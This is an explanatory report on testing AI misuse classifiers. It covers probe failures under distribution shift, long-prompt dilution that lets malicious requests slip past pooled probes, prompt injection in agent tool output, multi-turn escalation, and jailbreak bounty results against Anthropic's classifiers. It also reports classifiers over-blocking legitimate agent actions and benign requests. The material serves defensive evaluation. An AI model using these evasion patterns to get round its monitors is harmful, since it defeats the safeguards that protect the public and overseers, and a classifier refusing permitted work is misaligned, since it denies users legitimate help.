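The gaps run from 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points, but they are approximate because the two columns use different samples from each dataset. The Enron row is the most worrying for benign users. All the emails are harmless, so accuracy is one minus the false positive rate (FPR), which was 0.8% when the training data included Enron emails and 17.4% when it did not. A provider that relied on the first figure would expect to flag one email in 125 but would flag more than one in six.

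Datasets with similar descriptions can give very different results. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out separately. When Fomin held out both together, accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Holding out one dataset can therefore still overstate accuracy if a similar dataset stays in training.

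Ready-made classifiers have the same problem, because somebody else chose their training data. Fomin ran two published prompt-injection detectors on the collection. Deepset's detector caught nearly every attack but flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of benign prompts but caught only 8% of the planted instructions.

### Shortcuts, missing coverage and attempted remedies

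To find out whether shortcuts were available, Fomin trained another classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations that the main probe used, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list of more interpretable features. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time. Because 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, a classifier that can identify the dataset can usually predict the label too.

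Whether the classifier relied on those shortcuts is harder to establish. Fomin looked for features whose weight depended on the presence of one particular dataset, using this measure:

retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight with that dataset left out / weight with all datasets)

A retention near 1 means the feature stays useful whichever dataset is missing. A retention near zero means its usefulness came from one dataset, and a negative retention means the feature began to count in the opposite direction. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.3 the count would be 7, and with 0.7 it would be 28. Removing the 14 features lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts caused the gap.

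Missing coverage could explain some of the gap. A classifier that has never been trained on instructions hidden in emails may miss them even if it has learned no shortcuts. Consistent with this, Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that each mix benign and malicious prompts, so that the dataset alone does not determine the label. A random split hides both problems. Collecting benign and prohibited items from the same writers addresses shortcuts, while adding more sources addresses missing coverage.

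Part of the fall in AUC may also come from how it was calculated. The AUC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. A benign prompt can then score higher than a malicious one even though no single probe ranked them that way. The accuracies for individual datasets don't depend on comparing scores across probes, and most of them also fell sharply.

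Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none raised average accuracy on held-out datasets by more than 0.7 points. Giving small datasets more weight lowered it slightly, and deleting the parts of the activations that best predicted the dataset lowered it by 1.75 points. The deletion improved detection on one set of email attacks by 21.4 points but reduced detection of attacks in tool output by 34.4. Some of the information that identifies the dataset probably also identifies the attack, so deleting it removes some of what the classifier needs to detect attacks. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

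This workshop paper from Zenity, a security vendor, uses public datasets and no live traffic. Many of the prompts attack an AI system, whereas an intent classifier for weapons or cyberattacks is meant to detect users who want the system's help. The size of the gap therefore can't be applied to a provider's own classifier. Fomin also warns that the method can be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on how the chosen datasets compare with real traffic, and that it does not measure resistance to deliberate evasion. The study does establish that an AUC above 0.99 from cross-validation is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on data from a new source.

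### How Google DeepMind divided its data

Kramár and colleagues built distribution shifts into the test of their cyber-misuse probes for Gemini from the start. They kept some kinds of data out of training and used a still narrower selection to set thresholds:

| Kind of data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
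| Short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long benign prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks and automated red-teaming | No | No | Yes |

Even where the table has "yes" three times, the data differed between training, validation and testing. The ordinary traffic used in training came from one Google product, and the traffic for validation and testing came from another. The validation prompts excluded coding, which was the subject of every test prompt. Kramár and colleagues separated the prompts this way because they chose each probe's threshold on the validation data. If the test data had come from the same distribution, the error rates would have measured how well the threshold suited that distribution but given little evidence of how well it would transfer to others.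 Coding prompts are also hard for a cyber classifier because ordinary code can resemble attack code.

Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short hard negatives. These included questions about past incidents, requests to review code for vulnerabilities, and queries from people learning on security training platforms. The multi-turn hard negatives were synthetic conversations about security that seemed to be building towards an attack but never became malicious. The same experts worked on the malicious conversations, which makes it less likely that a classifier could separate them from the hard negatives by style. A tester can make more hard negatives by changing only the detail that makes a request prohibited. For example, a request to break into a named company's server can become a request to explain how someone else broke into it.

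To make the long prompts, Kramár and colleagues started with short coding requests. They had Gemini recall public code repositories on related subjects and added that code before or after the request, until the average prompt exceeded 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the malicious request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They then checked for leakage and found that 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks, about four fifths, contained requests that were also in the short training data. They report excluding these attacks, which would have tested the probe on requests it had already been trained on.

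Some of the test sets seem to have been small. Every published error rate for the multi-turn hard negatives is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 conversations. If so, the selected probe's false positive rate of 11.48% represents seven mistakes, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 22%. The appendix lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, but this is hard to reconcile with the exclusions, and nearly all the published rates fit a set of 231. Only large differences between classifiers on these sets are informative.

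### Results on short, long and multi-turn inputs

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% |
| Plain attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% |
| Maximum-based probe, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% |
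| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% |

The classifiers perform similarly on short attacks. When prompts were long, however, the plain attention probe missed seven in eight attacks, and a maximum-based probe caught every attack but also flagged most benign prompts. A test on short inputs would have shown little of this problem, because the maximum-based probe wrongly flagged only 1.12% of ordinary short prompts.

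A test without distribution shift could have led a developer to choose the plain attention probe, which misses most attacks in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues also compared their probes on 12 public classification tasks in which the training and test examples came from the same distribution, and the plain attention probe was among the best. The comparison is indirect, because those tasks covered subjects such as news and ethics and used a different model.

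A single summary score can also hide the problem. On the paper's weighted average of error rates, in which false positives on ordinary traffic count most, the plain attention probe scored 3.53% and the selected probe 2.64%. The scores differ by less than one percentage point, yet the plain attention probe misses 88% of long attacks and the selected probe misses 3%. A tester should therefore set a separate error limit for each kind of input.

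The published error of the selected probe is probably a little optimistic too. Kramár and colleagues chose it after comparing many designs on the test sets, and the best score in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck. A provider that chooses a classifier this way should keep another set of shifted data unused until it has made the choice.

### Why long prompts defeat averages and maximums

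A probe computes a result for every token and then combines the results into one score for the prompt, a step called pooling. Each pooling method has its own weakness on long inputs.

The linear probe averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a prompt of 500 tokens contains 50 that belong to a malicious request and score +20 each, while the other 450 score −1. The average is +1.1, so a threshold of zero catches the request. If the same 50 tokens appear in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, and the rest are harmless code scoring −1, the average falls to almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the request.

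An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which the weights depend on the activations:

score = Σ e^(aⱼ) vⱼ / Σ e^(aⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and aⱼ is a learned measure of the token's relevance. A full probe adds several such weighted averages, each from a set of learned weights called a head. If each malicious token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 malicious tokens receive 99% of the total weight in the short prompt. In the long prompt they receive only about 5%, so the weights delay dilution but do not prevent it.

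Taking the maximum solves this, because harmless text cannot lower the highest score. In Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design, each head finds its highest-scoring token and the probe adds those maximums. But every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If one benign token in a million scored high enough to trigger a flag, and these errors were independent, the chance of a false flag would be 0.05% for a prompt of 500 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Adding heads also adds maximums that can be wrong. A 20-head version of MultiMax flagged 82.14% of long benign prompts, compared with 7.76% for the standard version, though these designs also varied a lot between training runs.

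The selected probe combines the two methods. It computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of those averages. Harmless text outside a window can't dilute a malicious passage within it, and a single odd token matters less because it is averaged with its neighbours. This probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long benign prompts, although its developers had trained it only on short inputs.

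Adding long prompts to the plain attention probe's training data also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations take up so much memory. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, produces 4,096 numbers per token, so a prompt of a million tokens would generate about 8 gigabytes of activations at two bytes per number. The full set of long prompts did not fit in the memory of Google's accelerator chips, so the training system had to keep moving data in and out. A provider might accept that cost once for a final classifier, but it is a much greater burden during development, when Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and ran an automated search through about 2,500 designs.

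Prompted language models can fail on long inputs too. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed slightly fewer long attacks than short ones, but the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.41% of long attacks, compared with 11.37% of short ones. All these results come from artificial prompts in which the malicious request sits in one place, so they don't cover cases where a user spreads a request across a large document or where the surrounding code is itself part of the attack.

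### Conversations, languages and other kinds of text

The multi-turn attacks began with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and became openly malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed about three times as many of these as of the short attacks. Unlike the long prompts, multi-turn attacks appeared in its training data, but the published breakdown lists only 41 of them against 1,928 short attacks. A classifier can still do poorly on a format when its training data includes a few examples of it.

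Two other probes missed only 2.70% and 5.41% of multi-turn attacks, but they also flagged 70.49% and 75.41% of the benign security conversations. Without these multi-turn hard negatives, the two would have looked like the best probes in the study. Every test set of prohibited items in a new format therefore needs a benign counterpart in the same format.

A change of language can affect some classifiers more than others. Of the guard models that Wu and colleagues tested, only Llama Guard 4 did worse on Chinese prompts than on English ones, with an F1 of 57.40% against 69.13%. In Fomin's study, the probe caught 55.8% of a multilingual jailbreak collection when that collection was held out, against 78.6% accuracy on WildJailbreak, a mostly malicious set. The two collections differ in more than language, so the gap can't be attributed to language alone. Testing the same items in translation isolates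 the effect of language, if a fluent speaker checks that the label still fits each translation. Translations may miss the slang and mixed languages that people use, so the test should also include requests originally written in the target language.

A classifier may also be used on a kind of text that nobody has validated it on. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on users' prompts, models' final answers, and reasoning traces, which some models write before they answer. Fourteen of the guard models did best on prompts. WildGuard's F1 was 86.37% on prompts, 69.86% on answers and 59.63% on reasoning traces. Unsafe items made up a larger share of the prompts, which could explain part of the drop from prompts to answers. The shares for answers and reasoning traces were nearly equal (45% and 46%), so the ten-point drop between those two is better evidence that reasoning is harder to classify.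 A provider that moves a classifier from prompts to answers or reasoning needs a new test set, even if the topic and policy stay the same.

### From chat to agent actions

An AI agent carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files or send email. A classifier then reads mostly commands, file contents and tool output, which look very different from a typed question. Most published evidence on this shift concerns instructions planted by a third party, but it is relevant to intent classifiers because their input changes format in the same way.

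False positives and false negatives can both increase when traffic differs from the training data. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a prompt-injection classifier that was 98.8% accurate on held-out text but blocked 14 of 50 legitimate agent actions, such as writing files and sending email. Fokou attributes this to training on the wording of injection attacks instead of on agent actions. The classifier assigned these errors a confidence of 1.00, so a higher threshold would not have prevented them. With only 50 actions, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is about 17% to 42%, but even a 17% rate would make an agent very frustrating to use.

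Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, reports that Llama Guard 3, a model Meta built to detect harmful content, caught 85% of the violations in a hand-made set of 60 tool calls. It caught only 54% of the malicious instructions in a sample from AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents. It wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted calls and 10% of the benign instructions, so a tester who looked only at false blocks would have missed the drop in detection. The AgentDojo sample had only 35 malicious instructions, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%. Ray also scored those instructions as bare text, without the tool calls or history that would surround them in use.

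That missing history can decide whether an action is allowed. An agent may send a file because its user asked, or because a web page contained a hidden instruction to send it, and the tool call is identical. Ray built 123 pairs of such cases, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from tool output. A classifier that reads the action alone can do no better than chance. Given the context, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the unauthorised version higher in 116 pairs, tied in six and was wrong in one. A 3-billion-parameter model gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs, so supplying the context helps only if the classifier can use it. An intent classifier likewise needs context, and the ability to use it, to decide whether a user has permission to attack a server.

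Agents also react to being blocked, which a fixed test set cannot capture. Ray ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without a classifier that could stop its tool calls. The 3-billion-parameter classifier reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In one group of office tasks, no attack succeeded even without the classifier, yet blocking cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. In a separate run of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the classifier. Another five succeeded only with it, because a blocked action sometimes led the agent into a different attack. A tester therefore needs to run the agent with the classifier active and count completed tasks as well as blocked calls.

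An activation probe's results on agent traffic may not hold for a different model. InjecAgent is a dataset of malicious instructions in tool output. When Fomin held it out of training, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while a probe on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Model size does not fully explain the difference, since one probe on Llama 3.3 70B caught only 28.7%. A provider that replaces its model therefore has to repeat the agent tests, even if the probe's training data is unchanged.

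### Which shifts to test

Tests for distribution shift can be smaller than the main test of the FPR because they are meant to catch large failures. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent benign items without a false positive show that the rate is below about 1%. A sample of 300 is far too small to confirm an FPR of 0.05%, but it would easily reveal a classifier that flags most long prompts. A provider with limited time should begin with the formats that its product already accepts but the classifier's training data lacks.

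| Shift | How to build the test set | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| New source | Hold out each dataset, generating model or team of writers in turn | Accuracy is high in cross-validation and drops on the missing source |
| New product | Use ordinary traffic from a product that supplied no training data | False flags cluster in one product, such as a coding tool |
| Dangerous topic, permitted request | Have experts write benign counterparts to prohibited requests | The classifier flags most security or biology questions |
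| Long input | Place short items with known labels at the start, middle and end of long documents, and include long documents with no prohibited request | Misses rise with length, or the classifier flags nearly every long input |
| Several turns | Have the same writers produce conversations that become malicious and similar ones that do not | The classifier misses gradual escalation, or flags any long discussion of security |
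| Language | Translate the same items, have fluent speakers check them, and add requests first written in that language | One language has far more misses or false flags than the others |
| Answers and reasoning | Label each kind of text separately from the prompt | Results are good on prompts and poor on the model's own text |
| Agent actions | Record tool calls with the user's request and permissions, then rerun the tasks with the classifier active | The classifier blocks routine file and email actions, misses unauthorised ones, or stops the agent from finishing its tasks |
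| New underlying model | Retrain the probe and repeat every test above | Detection of one kind of attack collapses although the data is the same |

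## Testing against people who try to evade the classifier

People who want prohibited help deliberately change their requests to get past a classifier, and they learn something from every refusal. To measure how well the classifier holds up against them, a provider has to let capable people try to beat it, a practice known as red-teaming.

### What a fixed set of attacks leaves out

Many developers start with a fixed set of known attacks because it takes few resources to run. Sharma and colleagues tried synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including methods absent from the classifiers' training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, and no single method got answers to all ten target questions. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a similar system for a week, and one team found a method that worked on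 all eight of Anthropic's questions.

The fixed set was a poor guide to this outcome because nobody revised its attacks after a refusal. A fixed set also usually counts each attack once, while a real user can try again. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of working has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also asked a Llama 2 chat model 160 supposedly harmful questions, without disguising them, and drew 50 answers to each. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the questions. An earlier study that drew one answer per question had reported 31%, though with a different grader. Published comparisons sometimes mix success rates per attempt with success rates per question.

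Fixed test sets are still useful for comparing designs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testers whose work had not been used in training, and their best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. The testers had devised those attacks against other systems, so the figure doesn't show what they would have tried next against the probe.

### Designing the test

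Anthropic tests for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a domain. These jailbreaks matter most because building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them.

The provider first chooses the target questions. In Sharma and colleagues' first bounty programme, testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so an easier selection would have made the same system look much weaker. The policy must also forbid answering the chosen questions. Chouldechova and colleagues compared OpenAI's policy with ten questions on political activity from a published jailbreak test, and judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly permitted.

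The next decision is who takes part and what they earn. About 800 people applied to the first bounty. Anthropic invited 405, mostly after a language model scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and 183 became active. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method answered, and paid $95,000 in total. Testers earned the reward once an answer had half the detail of one from a model without safeguards, so they had little reason to look for methods that produced more. Later programmes paid extra for more detailed answers.

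Testers' effort is hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues estimated it by dividing the usage logs into short time slots and counting the slots in which each tester was active. They set the slot length using 69 testers' own reports of their hours. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and it may be too high if testers overstated their time. The total also depends on who counts as a tester. Anthropic reports about 3,700 hours and 300,000 chats for its public demonstration, counting only the 339 people who got past the first question. Counting all 13,960 users gives more than 10,000 hours and 800,000 chats.

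To grade testers' answers, Anthropic used models without safeguards to answer each question, had a language model list the key information those answers shared, and checked how much of it appeared in each tester's answer. The method is quick, but it rewards matching terms. Many high-scoring answers in the first bounty contained related technical detail without a usable procedure, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers had mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. Graders can also give too little credit. In the public demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question.

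Grading errors can make two equally safe systems appear to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed on each system and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. When successes are rare, experts can reread all of them and a sample of the failures.

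Finally, evaluators have to define success before testing begins. No report in the first bounty contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail, so the programme found no universal jailbreak. But nine reports contained answers to more than six, so the programme would have found nine universal jailbreaks if success had required only seven.

The test should cover the whole deployed system as well as the classifier. One report in the first bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier flagged an answer. An attacker could still have used those tokens.

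### Thirteen vulnerabilities against one

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues compared four of Anthropic's systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities testers found per thousand attempts. An attack counted if it drew answers to at least six of eight questions, with at least half the detail of answers from a model without safeguards. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts using a Poisson model, which assumes that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate.

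| System | Guarded model | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

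The oldest system's rate is 3.7 times the production system's, but their intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the two systems were equally easy to beat, we would expect the 14 vulnerabilities to divide in proportion to the attempts, with about three in the production system. The chance of it having one or none would be about 15%. The counts are compatible with the production system being anywhere from somewhat easier to beat than the oldest system to 150 times harder.

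More testing could have settled whether the two systems differ. If testers had made 695,000 attempts on the production system too and found three vulnerabilities, a difference that large would have had only about a 1% chance of arising between equal systems. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the oldest, the chance of finding so few would be about 4.5%. This is modest evidence that the newer designs are harder to beat, though the systems were grouped after the results were known.

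The real uncertainty is larger because attempts are not independent. The 198,000 attempts on the production system took an estimated 1,736 hours, or about two attempts a minute, so many were probably small revisions of the one before. A tester who discovers one weakness may turn it into several qualifying attacks, so the 13 vulnerabilities may come from fewer than 13 discoveries. Resampling by tester instead of by attempt would give a more realistic interval.

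The number of attempts also depends on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other work. A stricter classifier puts more users above that threshold, which adds attempts and lowers the rate. A tester whose attacks worked could be refused too rarely to be counted.

The test conditions also changed. For the two newest systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid less for methods that worked on only some questions. It also gave testers sample questions with their grading criteria. The lower payments for partial success could have reduced the number of attacks that barely qualified, while the extra help could have increased it. The guarded models differed too, and a newer model may refuse more even without classifiers.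 Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of model mattered much between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, because earlier work had found that the classifiers largely determine the system's robustness.

They also point out that the one vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time of the four systems. But the shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time, even if the systems are equally hard to beat. Average times are no clearer, since the only universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours, while the four on the oldest system took an average of 27. The production system did refuse a smaller share of live traffic than the oldest one, 0.05% against 0.073%, so its result did not come simply from refusing more.

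### What "none found" supports

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production system in those 1,736 hours. By the 3/n rule, we can say with 95% confidence that similar testers under the same conditions would find one less often than about once every 580 hours. Ten people working full time would reach 580 hours in about a week and a half.

The results of Anthropic's first bounty and its public demonstration are consistent, even though testers found no universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours of the bounty and found one in about 3,700 hours of the demonstration. If testers find one every 3,700 hours on average, 4,720 hours will pass without a discovery about 28% of the time. The bounty also tested a much stricter prototype, the one that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

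A classifier can appear robust if testing stops too early. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days of the demonstration, but four participants did so in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal, one borderline and two not universal. It had announced cash prizes on the third day, so the late successes may reflect stronger incentives as well as practice.

The testers' skill matters as much as the time they spend. Participants in the bounty on the two-stage cascade found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the programme did. Anyone who claims that testers found no way past a classifier should therefore report how many testers there were, their experience, hours and rewards, the tools they could use, and what the provider told them about the system.

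Testers have some advantages over real attackers. In the demonstration, they learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to build a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them. But a state or a well-funded group could spend far more than a few thousand hours, and would have no reason to report what it found.

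### Separating the classifier's refusals from the model's

An attack can fail because the classifier blocks it or because the model refuses. Counting both outcomes measures the safety of the whole system, which is what users and the public depend on. But a provider deciding whether to add, replace or retune a classifier needs to know how much the classifier itself contributes.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two for guard models placed in front of open-weight models. When a guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so an exact text match finds every block. A language model then identifies the model's own refusals among the remaining answers. The guard's share is

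share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

For one guard, the share depended almost entirely on what the guard could read:

| Text the guard read | Blocks per 100 attacks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The attack as the user sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the attack | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

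The last row describes the mistake of testing the guard on the original request instead of the disguised version. An evaluator has the original on file, but a deployed guard never receives it. Zhang and colleagues found that some testing software stores both texts side by side without marking which one the attacker sent, so a careful evaluator could make this mistake without noticing.

Even a correctly measured share doesn't show how much harm the classifier prevented, because the model might have refused the same requests anyway. To measure that, the tester saves the attacks, sends them to the same model with the classifier switched off, and grades both sets of answers in the same way. The tester credits the classifier only with stopping attacks that succeed without it and fail with it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the classifier blocked 28 of 100 attacks and accounted for 45%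 of refusals, but attack success fell only from 57% to 48%, a statistically insignificant drop. About 19 of the 28 blocked attacks would have failed anyway.

Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test on a random tenth of the prompts from their first bounty. Safety training lowered these prompts' success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding the input classifier cut it to 2% and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

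Replaying prompts also introduces a bias, because the testers wrote them to get past the classifiers. Many of the prompts changed the question so much that even a model without safety training rarely gave a harmful answer. People attacking the model alone would have written different prompts and probably succeeded more often, so the replay may understate what the classifiers contributed. A fairer control would have a second group of equally skilled testers attack the model without the classifiers, with the same questions and rewards, though this costs about twice as much.

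The control run also needs benign requests, because a classifier that blocks everything would stop every attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Google's Gemini models, the defence with the best safety score refused between 74% and 100% of comparable benign requests.

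## Running the classifier silently on live traffic

In a shadow deployment, the classifier reads live traffic and records what it would have done, but users get their answers as usual, even when it wrongly flags their requests. The team learns how the classifier treats requests that nobody thought to put in a test set.

Anthropic discovered such requests with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). On synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the benign ones. Anthropic then ran it on a percentage of Claude traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. The offline test had too few benign prompts to rule out such errors. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect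 concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts in all, and the classifier's detection rate and overall accuracy of 96.2% imply that only about 27% of them were benign. If about 80 were benign, finding no false positives shows only that the false positive rate (FPR) was below roughly 4%.

### The procedure

A shadow run is convincing only if the team can't adjust the classifier or the standard it must meet as the results come in.

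1. Freeze the system. This covers the classifier, its threshold, the text it reads and the version of the guarded model, because an activation probe depends on that model. Existing safeguards stay on.
2. Write the pass criteria before anyone sees live results. They should include the highest acceptable flag rate for each product, the lowest acceptable precision, the share of planted test cases that the classifier must catch, and the length of the run.
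3. Run the classifier without acting on its decisions, and log every score. In a cascade, also send the second stage a random sample of the traffic that the first stage passed. Otherwise the log can't show what a lower first threshold would have caught.
4. Have reviewers label samples of flagged and unflagged items, drawn by score band, without seeing the classifier's decisions.
5. Break the results down by product, language, topic and type of account.
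6. Trace every recurring false alarm to its cause and fix it. Then repeat the offline tests, in case the fix has weakened detection.
7. Restart the clock. Results from before the fix describe a different classifier, so the run has to begin again at its full length.

The breakdown can reveal differences between groups that an overall rate hides. Cunningham and colleagues found such a difference offline when they set a probe and two separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did.

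The run should last long enough to cover ordinary variation in what people ask about. A week would include working days and a weekend, but could easily miss a news event like the one that caused the nuclear classifier to make mistakes. If reviewers find someone getting serious help with a weapon, they should report the account immediately, even though the classifier takes no action during the run.

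### Privacy and planted test cases

Reviewing unflagged traffic means reading private conversations, nearly all of them innocent. Providers have avoided this in earlier stages. Anthropic validated the nuclear classifier on synthetic prompts partly to protect user data, and Sharma and colleagues got their benign training examples from contractors instead of production traffic. A shadow run makes this harder to avoid because its purpose is to find out what real users send.

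If a provider's rules allow staff to read only flagged conversations, they can estimate precision but can't look for misuse the classifier missed. If a customer's contract forbids storing conversations, the provider may be able to keep only scores and counts. It should then report how much traffic it couldn't review, since firms with strict confidentiality rules may use the model differently from other customers.

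Automated review reduces how much people have to read. Anthropic passed the nuclear classifier's flags to a system that summarises several flagged conversations together, and the added context showed that the discussions of the news were harmless. This helps with false positives but not with conversations the classifier missed, because the system reviews only flagged ones.

Planted test cases provide some evidence about detection without exposing anyone's conversations. Testers use test accounts to send known prohibited requests, along with benign requests that resemble them, and check which ones the classifier flags. Red-teamers unintentionally tested Anthropic's nuclear classifier this way when they sent deliberately concerning prompts without knowing it was running, and it flagged the prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many they sent, so recall can't be calculated from this episode.

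Planted cases also test the software around the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end. The result still depends on the testers' idea of misuse, so a classifier that catches 95 of 100 planted requests may do much worse with people who disguise their purpose in ways the testers didn't imagine.

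The team has to mark planted cases in the logs and leave them out of the traffic statistics. On the earlier example service, with 10 million conversations and 5,090 flags a day, 1,000 planted attacks would add about 900 flags if the classifier caught 90% of them, which would raise the measured flag rate by 18%.

### Anthropic's month of shadow running

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system silently on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage, a probe, sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, compared with about 10% in their earlier cascade, which used a small language model as its first stage. The complete system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

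The 0.05% flag rate includes correct flags as well as mistakes, so it is an upper limit on the FPR as long as the classifier flags prohibited queries more often than benign ones. The FPR is close to that limit when prohibited queries are rare. At 90% recall, a flag rate of 0.05% implies an FPR of 0.0491% if 1 query in 100,000 is prohibited, but only about 0.014% if 1 in 2,500 is, because most flags are then correct.

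Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the result as a 0.05% refusal rate "on harmless queries". But Cunningham and colleagues counted all queries and report no review of the flagged ones, so the number of harmless queries among them is unknown. The 0.05% is therefore an upper limit on the error rate, although the paper presents it as a measured rate. The actual error rate is probably close to that limit if misuse is rare.

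The month included the Christmas holidays, when students and laboratory staff probably send fewer technical questions. Sonnet 4.5 already had classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic's announcement. If one of them stopped an answer partway, the new system would have had less text to judge. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain how they counted such cases.

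### WildChat calibration against live results

Cunningham and colleagues used WildChat, a public dataset, to set the thresholds for their three earlier systems before putting them into production. Comparing the refusal rate on WildChat with the rate on live traffic shows how well the dataset predicted live refusals.

| System | How the threshold was set | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
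| Separate input and output classifiers | To refuse 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | To refuse 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Second stage alone to flag 0.1% of WildChat | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | WildChat rate not published | 0.050% |

The cascade's calibration differs slightly because it covers only the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. Since both stages must flag an exchange for it to be refused, the whole cascade would refuse at most 0.1% of WildChat.

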